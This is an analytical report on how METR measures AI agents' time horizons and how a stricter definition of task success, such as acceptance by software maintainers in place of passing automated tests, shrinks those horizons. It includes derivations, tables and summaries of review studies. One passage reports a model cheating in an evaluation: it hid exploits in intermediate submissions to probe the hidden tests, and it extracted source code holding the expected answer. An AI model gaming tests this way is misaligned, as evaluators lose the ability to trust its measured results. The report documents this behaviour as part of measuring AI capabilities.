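# How the definition of a finished task changes the measured time horizons of AI agents

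## How a time horizon is measured and where the definition of success enters

A time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by how long tasks take humans. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

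A measured time horizon depends on the completion criterion, the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. If passing its automated tests is enough, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon drops to about 8 minutes if the people who maintain the software must also be willing to merge the code. METR's original paper covers the completion criterion in one short paragraph.

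### Tasks and human times

METR starts from tasks that a program can mark. The first suite, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, described, had 170 tasks from three collections:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between one minute and 30 hours.
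- RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, the agent must repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps that take between one second and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these so that it could place models as weak as GPT-2 on the same scale.

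As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, which is not part of the suite. Its tasks come from large projects such as django and matplotlib, and its creators kept only those that were clearly described and could be graded automatically. Its human times were estimated rather than measured: annotators judged how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

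The paper uses only tasks that a program can mark. David Rein, one of its authors, gave several reasons for this in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR worries most about AI systems that are good at software, hacking and AI research, and developers put most of their effort there too. Such tasks are also easier to grade, because a short program can check whether code works but not whether a story is good. Ease of grading therefore influenced the choice of tasks before anyone ran an agent.

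A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

To measure how long each task takes humans, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (the nth root of the product of n times), which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the time someone needed to check that the task works.

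Leaving out failed human attempts is one of two choices in this step that matter more than they seem to. Of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original paper, only 286 succeeded, so nearly half were left out of the average. In a note published by METR, one of the paper's main authors defends this on the ground that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But an attempt abandoned after five hours is still some evidence of how long the task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with failed attempts included and found horizons 28–47% higher, though the speed at which they grow over time hardly changed.

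The other choice is whose time to use. METR's contractors start each task without prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own internal coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A "two-hour task" in this literature therefore means two hours for a capable new hire or freelancer, and someone who knows the project might finish it much sooner.

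### Fitting the curve

The agent then attempts every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task. The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, uses six, or about a thousand runs per model. Each run ends as a success or a failure, with nothing in between. METR then fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

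Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure estimates h and β separately for each agent. h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. β is the slope, which sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

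The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, the bracket times β must equal log 4, so with natural logarithms the 80% horizon is h·e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. An agent with that slope and a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, about 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Because the decline is gentle, a fairly small change in success rate can go with a large change in horizon.

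The hours in a time horizon are the hours a human would need, and they measure how hard the task is. METR's page explicitly rejects the common misreading that the horizon is how long an agent can run by itself. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person would, and running for two days does not show that an agent has a two-day horizon.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its apparent unreliability comes from differences among tasks that take people equally long.

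The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The relationship was still roughly a straight line, except for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

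Horizons at very high success rates are out of reach for a different reason, which is errors in grading. Suppose that 2% of the tasks have broken tests that reject correct work. Even a perfect agent would then score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. The METR note estimates that a usable 99% figure would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with errors in well under 1% of the labels.

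### How a score becomes a pass

Nothing in the formula mentions what success is. It takes in ones and zeros, and somebody has to decide beforehand which runs are which.

A task with a single right answer is simple to score as a pass or a failure. Many tasks instead have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs or how low a model's error gets. Kwa and colleagues turned these scores into passes and failures with a threshold for each task, meant to represent human performance. On HCAST tasks, the threshold is the target score that the human contractors were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score from human attempts that lasted between seven and nine hours.

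That RE-Bench threshold is a debatable completion criterion. An agent passes if it matches the score an average expert reaches after a working day. An agent just below that average scores 0, the same as an agent that produced nothing, and an agent that beats every human scores 1, the same as an agent that barely passes. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, about half of the expert attempts used to set the threshold would also fail it. METR could as reasonably have required the best human score, which would lower horizons, or any real improvement on the starting code, which would raise them. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the continuous scores directly, and OpenAI's o3, then the newest model in their data, was still above the long-run trend. This result is better evidence for the trend than for the absolute length of the horizons.

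The success criterion also affects the human times. On HCAST, agents and humans must reach the same target score to succeed, and only successful human attempts go into the average time. If METR raised the target, agents would fail more often, but the human time for the task would probably rise too, since people tend to need longer to reach a higher standard. A study that tightens the criterion for agents but leaves the human times unchanged compares careful work by agents with quick work by people, so the stricter horizon it reports will be somewhat too low.

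### What can count as finished

One task from METR's suite shows how much the possible criteria for success differ. The agent gets example files with the same data in two formats. It has to infer the rules for converting one format to the other and write a Python script that applies them. People need about 56 minutes. A company might want this script for its own records.

The least demanding definition of success is that the tests pass. A program runs the script on fresh files and compares the output with the correct output. Someone has to write the tests once, but marking a thousand attempts then takes almost no effort. However, the tests cover only what their writer thought to check, and a script that relies on a tangle of special cases can pass as easily as a clean one.

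A stricter criterion is that the tests pass and the agent broke no rule on the way, for instance by copying the correct output from somewhere on the machine. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating can't be detected from the final score alone, so someone has to examine how the agent reached it. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. This is part of why an evaluation takes a week or two when the runs should need only about a day.

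Success can also mean acceptance by a reviewer. In open-source software, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and a maintainer with authority over the project decides whether to merge it. The maintainer checks things that tests usually leave out, such as whether a colleague could understand the script, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it changes something nobody asked to change. An expert has to review every attempt, and two maintainers can reach different verdicts on the same script, whereas a test suite normally gives the same result each time.

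Code that a reviewer likes may still not be fit to deploy. Suppose the company runs the script every night with nobody watching. One night a record is malformed, or a file is a hundred times larger than the examples, or someone outside the company has written an input to do damage. A reviewer can read the script carefully and still not notice that it would fail in all three cases. Testing for such failures requires running the script for a while in a realistic copy of the company's systems, or at least adding tests for particular dangers such as security holes.

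The last criterion is that a client or employer accepts the work and uses it in place of what a person would have delivered. Meeting it can require questioning the instructions. For example, half of the old records might be wrong, and the company would need someone to notice that before converting them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, applied a criterion of this kind to six models, using real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Such studies are small because only people who know what the work is for can judge it this way.

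Work that meets one of these criteria does not always meet the less strict ones. A client in a hurry may accept a script that a careful reviewer would send back, and a good script can fail a test that requires a particular column order. But each criterion is generally harder to meet than the one before and costs more to check per attempt, so there is less evidence for the stricter ones. METR's published horizons use the second criterion, automatic scoring, with cheating runs reviewed and rescored. METR acknowledges on its page that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole.

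### Where the measurements stand

According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The removals and revisions mostly addressed confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on and scoring errors. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs.

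The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates. The newest models' time horizons now fall in this range, which is the weakest part of the scale.

| Model | Estimate from | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
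| o3 | January 2026 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 h or more | 8.5 to 55 h |

The January rows predate METR's March correction of a curve-fitting mistake, so the current figures may differ a little. The width of the intervals matters more than this correction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The model could already do nearly all the tasks in the suite, and with so few hard ones left, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours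 are unreliable with these tasks.

METR's next big update came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand and round, and it is based on a different set of tasks from the estimates in the table, so it can be compared only roughly with the earlier 16 hours.

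## How a stricter definition of success moves the measured horizon

A stricter completion criterion turns some successes into failures, and METR's curve determines how far the horizon then moves. The derivation below is original to this report and needs only the curve described above and an assumption about which successes become failures.

### When reviewers reject a fixed share of passing work

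METR's curve can also take the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the share of tasks of length t on which the agent passes the tests. Suppose that a share q of passing attempts also meets the stricter criterion, whatever the length of the task, and that no failing attempt does. Call q the acceptance share. The agent's strict success rate is then

q/(1 + (t/h)^β)

This equals one half when (t/h)^β = 2q − 1, so the 50% point moves from h to

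h(2q − 1)^(1/β)

If q is 0.5 or less, no such point exists, because reviewers would reject at least half of the agent's work even on tasks so short that it always passes the tests.

For any other success rate s, the horizon is h(q/s − 1)^(1/β). The table applies this formula to the agent from the earlier example, whose 50% horizon is 60 minutes and whose slope is 0.86.

| Acceptance share (q) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
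|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 min | 12 min |
| 0.95 | 53 min | 9 min |
| 0.9 | 46 min | 5 min |
| 0.8 | 33 min | none |
| 0.75 | 27 min | none |
| 0.6 | 9 min | none |
| 0.5 | none | none |

If reviewers reject a tenth of the passing work, the 50% horizon shrinks by less than a quarter, but the 80% horizon shrinks by more than half. An 80% horizon allows one failure in five. If reviewers reject one passing attempt in five, the agent can reach 80% only on tasks where every attempt passes. Broken tests make a 99% horizon unmeasurable for the same reason.

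Each step also removes a larger share of the horizon. Going from 0.9 to 0.75 shortens the agent's 50% horizon by 19 minutes, or about two fifths, and going from 0.75 to 0.6 removes two thirds of what is left. Real data could show an even sharper drop here, because both horizons lie in the flat stretch of difficulty that Fithian found, where a small loss of successes moves the 50% point a long way.

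The slope matters as much as the acceptance share, since 1/β is the exponent. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's data and found values of 1/β ranging from 0.99 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.65 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their 50% horizons were 218 and 664 minutes, respectively. If reviewers accepted the same 60% share of each model's passing work, the horizons would fall to about 44 and 47 minutes, and Opus's threefold lead would nearly vanish.

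That example probably exaggerates the problem. Estimates of each model's slope are noisy, and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicts unseen results better than separate slopes. With a single slope, applying the same acceptance share to every model shortens all their horizons by the same factor, so the models keep their relative leads.

### When the penalty depends on difficulty

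A constant acceptance share is a blunt assumption, because it has reviewers rejecting one-minute scripts as often as two-day projects. An alternative is that the stricter criterion lowers the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount δ at every task length. The whole curve then slides to the left without changing its slope, and the horizon becomes

h·e^(−δ/β)

The 80% horizon shrinks by the same factor as the 50% horizon, and neither reaches zero. For the agent in the table, δ = 1 would cut the 50% horizon from 60 minutes to 19 and the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to just under 4.

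This penalty is small on easy tasks and grows as tasks get harder. When the agent passes the tests 99% of the time, reviewers would accept about 98% of the passing work. When it passes half the time, they would accept 54% of the passing work, and on very hard tasks that share approaches 37%.

There is evidence that the penalty is nearly constant. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the answers of 41 language models to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A score of 7 out of 9 meant that the answer was usable without edits and just good enough, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The answers and ratings are the same at every threshold, so any difference between the curves comes from the threshold alone.

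Raising the threshold from 7 to 8 lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.45 on one-minute tasks and 0.42 on 1,000-minute tasks. The two curves were almost parallel, but the slope was somewhat flatter at the highest threshold, so the drop was slightly smaller on longer tasks.

When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a great deal. In the same data, the overall success rates at the three thresholds were 60%, 49.7% and 27%, and the fitted curves imply 50% horizons of about 100 hours, 2.6 hours and a fifth of a second. The last figure is implausible, and the first two differ almost fortyfold because of a ten-point difference in success. The slope here is only about a quarter of what Mertens and colleagues got from METR's data, so these figures don't apply to software tasks. But when the time horizon is applied to office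 work, the choice of criterion is likely to affect the result far more than anything else.

A stricter criterion can also require repeated success. For example, a company might count a task as within an agent's ability only if the agent completes it four times out of four. In Zhao's statistical model, this too moves the curve without changing its slope. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, in which the four-out-of-four requirement shortened 50% horizons by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 on average.

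If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, requiring four successes in a row would shrink the horizon of the agent in the table about sevenfold. The measured effect is much smaller because agents tend to solve a given task every time or never. Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected under independence. The requirement therefore lowers the horizon about as much as having a reviewer reject a quarter of the passing work.

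### What happens to the doubling time

If the acceptance share and the slope are the same for every model, a stricter definition of success shortens every horizon by the same factor, so the horizon still doubles just as fast. On METR's chart, which has a logarithmic vertical axis, every point moves down by the same distance. Replacing the constant acceptance share with a constant log-odds penalty gives the same result.

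The stricter horizon doubles faster than the tests-only horizon if the acceptance share is higher for newer models. Suppose the tests-only horizon grows sixteenfold in two years, doubling every six months, while the acceptance share rises from 0.6 to 0.75. With a slope of 0.86, the stricter horizon grows 46-fold and doubles every 4.3 months. If the share instead falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the stricter horizon takes nearly ten months to double.

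Evidence about how much a stricter definition of success lowers the horizon doesn't show how it affects the horizon's growth over time. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 50 minutes when tests determine success and 8 minutes when maintainers do. But its confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is too wide to settle how the choice of criterion affects growth.

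A change in slope has a similar effect. By Zhao's estimates, the horizon grew 3.5-fold between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the curve also became flatter, so with a constant acceptance share of 0.75, the stricter horizon would have grown only 2.4-fold.

Flat slopes can also make progress look faster than it is. If the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise by g per month, the horizon doubles every β·log 2/g months, so halving the slope β halves the doubling time. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve at their lowest threshold and 3.2 to 4.5 years at their highest, superior work. The horizon nevertheless doubled fastest for superior work, every 1.6 months, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 months at the two lower thresholds. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, and point out that an almost flat curve that barely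 rises would have an extremely short doubling time.

The most consequential case is an acceptance share that falls with the length of the task itself. Suppose that reviewers accept 90% of passing work on one-minute tasks and five percentage points less each time the length doubles. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Tests-only 50% horizon | Stricter 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 19 min |
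| 4 hours | 47 min |
| 16 hours | 97 min |

If the tests-only horizon doubles every six months, the stricter horizon takes about nine months to double at first and then about eleven. Even for an agent that passes every test, the stricter horizon can never exceed 4 hours 16 minutes, because reviewers accept only half of the passing work on tasks of that length.

A constant log-odds penalty also makes the acceptance share fall with task length, but it creates no such limit. The penalty's effect on the share depends on how hard a task is for a particular agent, so a better model can take on longer tasks before the share falls. Forecasts therefore depend on why reviewers reject long pieces of work. A large change to a codebase has more places to break a convention, whoever writes it, and rejections for that reason would slow the growth of the horizon under the stricter definition. If reviewers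 mostly reject work that the agent was struggling with anyway, that horizon would keep growing at the same pace. Both probably happen, and we can't separate them using an average acceptance share.

### Why the published horizon will be different

The formulas above give the task length at which the true success rate crosses 50%. METR's procedure instead refits the logistic curve to the new passes and failures. That curve always approaches 100% on very short tasks, so it cannot level off at a lower rate such as 90% or 50%.

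In METR's study, maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half as many patches as passed the tests, before any correction for noise in their decisions. If that ratio were the same for tasks of every length, no 50% horizon would exist. METR still obtained one for every model by refitting the curve, but warned that the estimates require extrapolation because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Sonnet 4.5's 8-minute horizon is therefore good evidence of a large drop, but weak evidence that maintainers would accept half of its work on 8-minute tasks.

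Even under a single definition of success, an agent's actual success rate on tasks near its fitted 50% horizon can be far from 50%. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a published horizon of 59 minutes. The model succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

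Failures on easy tasks cause a different distortion, because the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out to be wrong. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on short tasks and the agent succeeds on only 90%, the procedure usually reduces the penalty by flattening the curve.

Alexander Barry measured this effect in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note that METR published in March 2026. He changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and refitted the curve. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Without the early failures, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it stayed high for longer and then crossed 50% sooner. Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive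 because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of its curve.

A stricter criterion can do the reverse, by adding failures on easy tasks. Take an idealised suite with a large number of tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 60 hours. The agent's slope is again 0.86 and reviewers accept 90% of passing work at every length. Refitting METR's curve, without its weighting of task families, gives these results:

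| Tests-only 50% horizon | True 50% point under the stricter criterion | Refitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 46 min | about 38 min |
| 40 hours | 31 hours | about 68 hours |

For an agent whose horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, refitting the curve exaggerates the loss. If the horizon is near the top of the range, the stricter criterion *raises* the reported 50% horizon, even though the agent succeeds less often at every length. The 80% horizon, however, falls from 8 hours to about 1.4. The 50% horizon can rise only if reviewers reject a fair amount of short work, which flattens the curve. If nearly all the rejections are on long tasks, the curve gets steeper instead.

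The two horizons can move in opposite directions because the curve has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. For the same reason, progress on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, as METR pointed out in an earlier note.

A mistake in METR's curve fitting produced the same pattern. Until METR corrected the procedure on 3 March 2026, it included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. According to Barry, this tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, while 80% horizons were generally too low. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

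### Criterion effects beside other uncertainties

Barry's note also estimates how much other reasonable choices would change the results. His estimates appear below, next to the crossing points for an agent with a slope of 0.86.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another curve shape, recent models | down by up to 35% | up by up to 100% |
| Correcting for noisy task times, strongest models | down about 30% (0 to 60%) | up about 20% (0 to 50%) |
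| A different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | not given separately |
| Stricter criterion, q = 0.9 | down 23% | down 55% |
| Stricter criterion, q = 0.75 | down 55% | no horizon |
| Stricter criterion, q = 0.6 | down 85% | no horizon |

Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including some that assume no particular shape. Because people also fail perhaps one trivial task in 100 or 200, one method multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, which gives it a ceiling of 99.5%. This multiplier is equivalent to a constant acceptance share, and the method predicted unseen results about as well as METR's standard curve. Researchers who compare two criteria could estimate the ceiling from the data. Rejections of easy work would then lower the ceiling without distorting the slope.

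The correction for noisy task times is much less certain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, since the highest values in noisy data are usually too high. To get a rough estimate of the effect, he added more noise, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise.

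He considers the choice of tasks the largest uncertainty. Removing the tasks that METR has made public changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it reduces Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a few RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved on every attempt after its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed.

The definition of the 80% horizon is also disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for AI as a task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length and at 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is meant to approximate the horizon on randomly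 picked tasks, and a statistician who works with METR used that definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Because these estimates differ so much, 80% horizons under stricter and looser success criteria can be meaningfully compared only if the same method produced both.

If reviewers reject one passing attempt in ten, the effect on the 50% horizon is about as large as the effect of choosing another curve. If they reject one in four, the effect is larger than Barry's central estimate for the effect of any choice of method, and comparable to the uncertainty from the sample of tasks. But a new sample could move the horizon in either direction, while a stricter criterion can only lower the true success rate. Most of the alternative methods lower the 50% horizon but raise the 80% horizon, so they can't compensate for an overly generous definition of success.

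## The same code graded by tests and by maintainers

Measuring the acceptance share requires grading the same attempts twice, once with tests and once as a reviewer would. METR has done this in two studies, a small pilot in August 2025 and a larger one in March 2026. In both, reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests. The evidence is much less clear on whether newer models are closing the gap.

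### A pilot with one model

METR began the pilot because two of its results seemed to conflict. It had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour, and an agent that can do half of all hour-long tasks alone ought to save people time. But in METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, even though many of their tasks took about an hour.

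METR's *Research Update* examines whether automated grading explains the conflict. METR took 18 issues (bug reports or requests for new features) from two software projects in the trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic agent program, without seeing the tests the human author had written for the same change.

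The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them, skipping three for lack of time. They judged that the project could not merge the code from any of the 15 without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
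|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each of the 15 submissions had at least three of these five problems. Apart from errors in the core function, the problems were about as common in the runs that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR staff compared the agent's code with the human version and made a rough guess that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Even a passing submission therefore left about a third of the original work to do.

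One of the passing runs shows what the reviewers objected to. The issue asked for a function that cuts text only between grapheme clusters. A grapheme cluster is what a reader sees as a single character, although a computer may store it as several codes. An emoji of a family of four consists of seven. JavaScript's ordinary function for cutting text can split a cluster. The human author had written 26 tests for the new function, with Hindi and Chinese text, skin-tone emoji and positions counted from the end.

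The agent's function passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human one. But the agent had written its own routine to find and count the clusters, even though the library already had a function for counting them, and had added redundant input checks. Its tests, documentation and formatting also fell short. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes. Users would probably never notice them, but the maintainers would have more code to maintain.

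In another task, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. Its version skipped empty positions and returned the array, while the human version did neither. The issue didn't specify these behaviours and no test checked them, so both versions pass.

The pilot is too small to estimate what share of passing code maintainers would accept. Even if they would accept half of it, there would be about a 6% chance of four passing runs all failing review. The reviewers were also METR staff rather than maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code. The pilot does weaken the competing explanation that the agent found the core logic of real projects unusually difficult. The agent succeeded on 38% of tasks averaging 1.3 hours, which is close to the rate expected from its one-hour horizon. Those 1.3 hours are maintainers' time, and METR's usual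 contractors would probably have needed much longer.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

For the March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers with the authority to merge code. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 95 come from these three projects. Models pass the tests on these issues about as often as on the whole benchmark.

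The attempts came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the resulting pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They did the reviews on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issue was open.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and it removed leftover debugging files that would have counted against the agents. It also mixed in 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68 to allow for noise in the verdicts. The maintainers saw each issue several times with different solutions, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went along.

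The review differed from normal practice in two ways. The projects' automatic checks don't run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests in the pull request, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This was generous to the agents, but it wouldn't have made any submission in the pilot acceptable, because each had at least two other problems.

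METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they accepted work for one issue. About 44% of all attempts failed the tests, so if maintainers would accept one in 27 of those, the overall merge rate would rise by less than two percentage points. METR didn't choose the patches at random, so the one-in-27 rate is uncertain, but it would have to be far higher to change the merge rate much.

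After adjustment for noise, the models' success rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher under test grading than under maintainer grading, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests on about 56% of attempts, so these gaps correspond to an acceptance share of about 0.57 with the adjustment and 0.37 without it.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or that maintainer's own strictness.

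### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. From most to least serious, the reasons were that the patch didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that it worked but was badly written. Patches rejected for the first two reasons were clearly false passes, because the software wouldn't have worked properly. Some of the gap between the two sets of grades therefore comes from problems the benchmark's tests missed, and better coding style wouldn't close that part.

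Successive models failed in different ways. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of accepted patches rose sharply, but so did the share that passed the tests without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the best Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

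Maintainers can reject a patch over a small flaw, so METR also tried a more lenient threshold. The maintainers had rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and METR counted any patch rated at 80% or more as a success. About 85% of the golden patches met this threshold. METR describes the results as very similar to the main ones, with scores about half of those from the tests. In the unadjusted figures, however, the gap between test and maintainer scores shrinks from 34.9 to 23.8 points. So roughly a third of the unadjusted gap consists of patches that maintainers rejected but considered nearly finished, while the rest needed more than minor fixes.

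The golden patches in the March study were also small, altering about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the pilot. We'd expect the pilot's worse result if the acceptance share falls as tasks get longer, but its reviewers, projects and requirements were different too. Neither study compares acceptance on short and long tasks of the same kind, the comparison that matters most for forecasting.

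### The horizons recomputed

In an appendix, METR fitted its logistic curve to both sets of verdicts:

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5-fold |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9-fold |
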